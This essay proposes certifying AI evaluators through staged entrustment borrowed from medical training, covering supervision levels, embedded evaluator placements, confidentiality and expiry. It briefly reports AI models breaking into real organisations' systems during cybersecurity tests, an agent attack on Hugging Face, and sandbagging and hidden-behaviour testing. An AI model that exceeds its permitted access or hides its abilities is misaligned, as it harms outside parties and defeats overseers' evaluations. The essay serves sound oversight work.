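| 1. Run a fixed benchmark and report the score with its uncertainty | Produce a wrong number, which others can usually reproduce and correct | 4 | 24 months |
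| 2. Review logs for cheating, crashes and other invalid runs | Make a model look stronger or weaker than it is | 4 | 12 months |
| 3. Set up a contained test environment | Harm people who have nothing to do with the test | 4, plus a second person's check | 12 months |
| 4. Find a model's best performance on ordinary tasks | Leave an ability unnoticed | 4 | 6 months |
| 5. Elicit a dangerous capability | Leave a serious threat unnoticed, or leak output that would help an attacker | 3 | 6 months |
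| 6. Search for hidden behaviour | Clear a faulty model or accuse a sound one | 4 | 12 months |
| 7. Check a developer's safety claim against its internal records | Lead the public to rely on a safeguard that doesn't work | 4 | 24 months |
| 8. Write and sign the conclusion | Claim more than the evidence supports | 4 | 12 months |

A trainee could be at level 4 for benchmarks and level 1 for signing conclusions, so the certificate would list each task separately. Nobody could qualify to elicit dangerous capabilities alone, because if a model writes working instructions for a weapon, a second person should know that they exist and where they are stored.

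Each of the eight tasks is broad, so the certificate should name a specialty for task 5, such as hacking or virology, and all the observations for that task should come from that specialty.

### The breaches of July 2026

A mistake in setting up the test environment can do more damage than a wrong score. In July 2026 Anthropic disclosed that its models had broken into the systems of three real organisations during cybersecurity tests. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) explains that the models were supposed to attack made-up targets in a sealed environment and had been told they had no internet access. A misconfiguration had left that access open. Anthropic and the outside partner that supplied the environments had misunderstood each other, and neither noticed.

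A hospital supervisor protects a patient who at least knows that a trainee is present. These three organisations had no part in the tests, and the two that Anthropic managed to reach had not detected the activity. The runs were also poor measurements, because a model that breaks into the wrong company hasn't done the task being scored.

Checking a sample of runs afterwards would probably not have caught the problem. Anthropic reviewed 141,006 runs and found that six were involved in the incidents. A supervisor who read 1,000 of those runs at random would have had about a 4% chance of seeing one of the six. Testing the connections before the first run would have been much more likely to catch the problem. Anthropic lists that test and live monitoring among the measures that could have revealed it sooner.

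Nothing in Anthropic's account suggests that an unsupervised beginner was to blame. Both companies had experience with such tests, so a rule only for trainees might have made no difference. An entrustment scheme would help mainly by making one person accountable for the test's boundary, including the part a partner builds, and by requiring evidence that this person can find gaps in that boundary.

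### One task in full

Task 3 could look like this when written as an EPA with the usual eight headings:

| Heading | Illustrative entry |
|---|---|
| Title | Setting up a contained environment for testing an AI agent |
| What it includes and excludes | Includes agreeing the boundary with partners, building the environment, testing every route out of it, writing the model's instructions, watching the runs and stopping them. Excludes tests that need live internet access |
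| Risks if done badly | Damage to outside systems, stolen passwords, invalid results |
| Link to standards | The organisation's security policy and its contract with the developer |
| Knowledge, skills, attitudes and experience | Networks and access controls, what agents try when they are stuck, willingness to stop an expensive run, three practice environments |
| Evidence for the decision | Ten observed set-ups, two of them with a planted gap, and comments from security staff and partners |
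| Level to reach | 4, plus a second person's check |
| Expiry | After 12 months, or as soon as the work involves a new kind of agent |

The supervision levels then describe what happens on the day:

1. The trainee watches an evaluator build an environment and explains why each connection is open or closed.
2. The trainee builds one while the supervisor sits alongside and repeats every check.
3. The trainee builds and checks one alone. Before the first run, the supervisor reads the record and tries to reach the internet from inside.
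4. The trainee decides when the environment is ready. A colleague still tests the connections.
5. The trainee supervises others and settles disagreements with partners about who checks what.

A colleague checks the evaluator's work at level 4 because anyone can miss something, not out of distrust. Surgical teams count their instruments for the same reason, however senior the surgeon is.

For the planted gap, the supervisor would leave open a route to a harmless dummy server and see whether the trainee finds it before declaring the environment ready. Unlike most workplace observations, this one would have a definite right answer. The supervisor would have to close the gap before any real run, and a third person should confirm that it is closed.

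### Supervisors' time

If each of 20 candidates needs ten observations for each of the eight tasks, supervisors have to make 1,600 observations. Suppose each observation, including the discussion afterward, takes one hour for three of the tasks, four hours for another three and 16 hours for the remaining two, which might be eliciting a dangerous capability and checking a safety claim. One candidate then needs 470 hours of a supervisor's time, and 20 candidates need 9,400. At 1,600 working hours a year, that would occupy nearly six people full time for a year. If the scheme lasted two years and supervisors gave it a fifth of their time, it would need about 15 supervisors.

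Few organisations could spare 15 part-time supervisors. METR appears to employ a few dozen people, so 15 would be a large part of its staff. The UK AI Security Institute has said it has over 100 technical staff and could provide them more easily, although many of its staff build tools or do research and may not be suitable supervisors. Smaller groups would have to share supervisors with other organisations.

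Sharing would also improve the evidence. Under the invented variances used earlier for hospital supervisors, ten ratings have a reliability of 0.71 if they come from ten people, but 0.45 if they come from two. A small evaluation group that trained its own staff would usually be closer to 0.45.

There may also be too few real evaluations. By the end of 2025 the UK institute had reported testing more than 30 advanced models in about two years, or roughly 15 a year. An evaluation usually has one final conclusion, so if only one trainee drafted each conclusion, 20 trainees would need more than 13 years to draft ten each. If all 20 instead wrote their own conclusions from the same evidence before seeing the official one, they would need only ten evaluations, which the institute could finish in under a year. However, practice conclusions have no consequences, so supervisors would not see how a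 trainee behaves when a developer objects.

Counts of evaluations are hard to compare between organisations because evaluations differ so much in scope. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* assessed companies rather than single models, using their most capable internal models and private information about how they monitored AI. Working on that one report could give an evaluator far more practice than a week of tests on one model.

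### Fellowships

People who want to enter the field can already apply for several programmes. MATS pairs participants with experienced researchers for ten to twelve weeks, and some participants continue for longer. The Anthropic Fellows Program pays people to work for several months on a research project with a mentor. ARENA, in London, runs a technical course of about a month that includes building evaluations.

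These programmes select participants carefully, and a mentor's reference can help someone get a job, so they work as informal credentials. None of the three appears to end with a formal decision that a participant can do a named evaluation task without supervision. Participants usually produce a paper or a project, which has the same weakness as a surgeon's logbook.

A fellowship could add such a decision with little extra work. In twelve weeks, a fellow might reach level 3 for running benchmarks and reviewing logs. Observing each task ten times, for an hour each time, would take 20 hours of supervisors' time per fellow. Employers would learn what level each graduate had reached on each task, and the organisers would find out whether supervisors agree with one another before anyone built a larger scheme.

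### Placements inside AI companies

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) committed Anthropic, which he runs, to giving a team of outside evaluators ongoing, employee-like access. The team would check whether the company follows its safety practices, report incidents and help assess how it trains its models. Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan* reports that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said his company would adopt the approach too.

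These placements could be valuable for training because evaluators can't do some of their work from outside a company. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests of a finished model could not have caught the attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents, since the problem arose much earlier in development. Many risks also depend on a company's procedures, such as whether its monitoring covers every use of a model. It is hard for trainees to learn to check safety claims against internal records without access to such records.

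By the end of November 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI had announced several arrangements. Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026) describes METR's placement at Anthropic. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) and Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describe two of the four arrangements at OpenAI.

| Placement | People and length | Limits on publication |
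|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Six people | Anthropic cannot block a report but can require redactions in narrow categories |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Six people for four months | OpenAI can ask for redactions, though not merely because a finding is unfavourable |
| Transluce at OpenAI | Six weeks from early December | OpenAI can ask for redactions, and Transluce cannot publish results on internal-only models |

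None of the three is a training placement, and they have little spare capacity. In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs says six people cannot audit a frontier AI company and will spend most of their capacity just keeping up. Even if METR and Apollo Research each gave one of their six places to a trainee and changed trainees every four months, only six people a year would get a placement, so a group of 20 would take more than three years.

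Short visits would be worse, because a team with so little time can't spend half a day watching a beginner. Three researchers, two of them from METR, spent a total of six days on site at OpenAI investigating the Hugging Face attack. According to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026), they had so much material that they handed much of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgment they considered significantly worse than that of human researchers.

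The terms of access also restrict what a trainee could learn. Residents learn a lot by asking whoever is nearby. At OpenAI, Apollo Research must involve the company before talking substantively with an employee who is not on an approved list. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety group Nightingale, says in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that only two of the four assessors seem able to talk to employees and none can read the company's internal messages. OpenAI replies that assessors can ask to speak to others and that no standards for embedded evaluations exist yet. It expects to deepen the arrangements over time.

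### Confidentiality and the host company

A competence committee needs to see the work it is judging, but confidentiality rules may prevent that. A trainee's best reasoning might rest on training data that no committee member is allowed to read. Information from conversations is especially hard to share. Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* that Apollo Research can publish what it learned from OpenAI's employees only if the company formally confirms it or Apollo Research can establish it independently.

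A placement agreement could let two committee members read the trainee's work on the company's premises. Without such a clause, the committee would have to rely on a single rater, the trainee's supervisor inside the company. Transluce has negotiated a comparable arrangement for its findings, under which its unredacted report will go to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board.

Trainees might also see too narrow a range of cases. Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews* describes talks about stopping evaluators embedded at one company from working at another at the same time. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* includes cool-off periods among its protocols. These precautions are reasonable because an evaluator could carry trade secrets to a rival, but they make it hard to rotate trainees between companies as residents rotate between wards. A trainee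 who had only examined one developer's models would need the rest of their observations on public models.

Dependence on the host is harder to fix. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, the California legislator behind the state's two auditor laws, told Jefferson Public Radio that evaluators say they must be careful because they want companies to let them back in. Trainees have another reason to be careful, because the host might be a future employer. Staff at the host company may be wary too. CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) reports that OpenAI fired three employees in October, two of whom believe they were fired for how they had communicated with outside evaluators. OpenAI says they broke its rules on sensitive information and denies discouraging such contact. Whatever the reason for the firings, employees who fear for their jobs will tell a trainee less.

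Anthropic already grants evaluators autonomy in stages, which Infobae describes as three tiers. Organisations in the lowest tier do limited reviews and need Anthropic's approval to publish. Those in the middle tier get more information and can publish without permission. Only METR has reached the top tier. Anthropic told Reuters that it reserves the right to approve reports by new firms while they learn how its models work and establish a working relationship.

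This resembles entrustment, except that the company under examination decides who has earned more trust. An attending physician who trusts a resident too much is responsible for any harm to the patient. Anthropic would be giving more freedom to people whose job is to find fault with it, and it might find agreeable evaluators easier to trust. The host's staff can reasonably report whether a trainee protected confidential data, but they should have no say in whether the trainee's findings were good enough to pass.

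Both Amodei and Anthropic compare embedded evaluators to the examiners that regulators place inside large banks. American bank examiners are also a useful precedent for training. They typically work under supervision for several years and pass a test before they receive a commission to lead examinations. They work for a public regulator, so a bank can't choose its own examiner or refuse to have one back. AI evaluators could get part of that protection if companies paid into a common fund and somebody else assigned the work. Caroline Siegel-Singh suggested pooled funding when she spoke to Jefferson Public Radio, which reports that Anthropic has endorsed the idea. But Anthropic pays its first embedded evaluator, Accenture, directly, and Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* points out that Anthropic and Accenture already run a joint business group.

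### Few cases and late answers

A medical resident sees thousands of patients and often learns by the next morning whether a treatment worked, while AI evaluators see far fewer models and may never learn whether their judgments were right. For example, open internet access in Anthropic's tests had let models reach real systems as early as April, but nobody found out until late July, after OpenAI had disclosed its own incident.

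The shortage of cases is partly solvable because a model, unlike a patient, can be copied. A developer can give 20 trainees the same model on the same day, and an organisation that keeps its logs can reuse an evaluation for years. Supervisors can then compare 20 attempts at one case, which hospitals can rarely do.

Planted faults give trainees immediate feedback, but only about those faults. For real models, trainees could record predictions before release. A trainee might give an 80% probability that within six months outsiders will show the model completing a certain kind of attack without help. The committee would score each prediction when its time is up, and it would need dozens of them to assess a trainee. If a trainee makes 40 independent predictions at 80% and that probability is right each time, about 32 should come true, but luck could easily produce anything from 27 to 37.

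Predictions can also be hard to score, because if nobody demonstrates an ability within six months, the model may lack it or nobody may have looked hard enough. Repeated assessments of the same company would help, and METR designed its *Frontier Risk Report* to be repeated periodically. A trainee who judged a company's monitoring adequate in one round could compare that judgment with the next round's findings.

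### The first examiners

The first people to make entrustment decisions must do so without having been through one themselves. New medical specialties solved this problem in different ways. The first American specialty board, for ophthalmology, began in 1916, when three medical societies appointed members to examine their colleagues. The American Board of Surgery, founded in 1937, admitted a group of established surgeons without an exam. This was quick and brought in respected people, but it relied on their reputations instead of testing their ability.

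Emergency medicine was stricter because everyone had to pass an exam. Its American board started in 1976, when few emergency doctors had trained in the field, and tried out a draft exam to check that it separated emergency physicians from medical students. When the exam opened in 1980, doctors without a residency in emergency medicine could qualify to sit it through five years and 7,000 hours of practice. For its first decade, the board also included representatives of older specialties, who had no stake in how the new specialty was defined.

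The practice route closed in 1988. Some doctors who had missed it sued in 1990, and the case lasted until an appeals court ruled against them in 2005. A new board that plans to close its own practice route should give experienced candidates plenty of notice.

AI evaluation could follow the example of emergency medicine. About 30 experienced evaluators from different organisations might each examine a set of models whose faults they don't know. Those who did best would become examiners for two years, and their scores would be public. Specialists in computer security, biosecurity and educational testing would join them. No examiner would judge a colleague from the same organisation, which could be awkward to arrange because so many people in the field have worked together.

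The founders might not do well at finding planted faults. The UK institute's blue team misjudged most of the models in its sandbagging game, and its members were not beginners. If the best available evaluators find only half of the planted faults, the board should publish that figure. It would be unfair to demand more of trainees than the examiners can do, and readers of an evaluation ought to know how much a qualified person is likely to miss. The founders might also reward people who work the way they do, as script concordance panels may do in medicine. Cases with known answers limit this risk, because trainees can be given credit for finding the fault even if their method is unfamiliar.

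### When entrustment should expire

Brundage and colleagues warn that an accurate audit conclusion can become misleading within days or weeks. An evaluator's skills last longer, but some still become outdated quickly. Ryan Greenblatt, who led the work on password-locked models, helped investigate the Hugging Face attack. Afterwards, Mother Jones reports, he acknowledged that good approaches were lacking for understanding what AI agents do when many work together. Few people know more about elicitation than Greenblatt, but that expertise had not prepared him for this problem.

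Some skills go out of date faster than others. Calculating a confidence interval will be the same in five years, but the best way to draw out a model's abilities may change with the next release. Under the proposed scheme, an entrustment therefore lasts two years for benchmarks and six months for elicitation. The scheme could also borrow an idea from audit reports and attach conditions to each entrustment. Someone who qualified by testing single agents would drop from level 4 to level 3 for that task when asked to test a group of them. They would then work under closer supervision, as with the annual test for people who read Pap smears, until a few observations had gone well.

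Expiry adds a lot of work. With the periods in the table, each certificate holder would renew nine entrustments a year. If each renewal took one observed task, 100 holders would need 900 observations a year, compared with 800 a year to train 20 new people over two years. The certifying body could cut the 900 to 300 by sending every holder the same new planted-fault material for reviewing logs, elicitation and hidden behaviour, because only three of each person's nine renewals would then need an observer.

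A new generation of models is new to supervisors too, so they should renew on a case with a known answer before they judge anyone else. Until enough of them have done so, everyone would work at level 3 with that generation, and no evaluator could sign a conclusion about it alone. Developers would dislike the delay because it would come just when they want to release a model.
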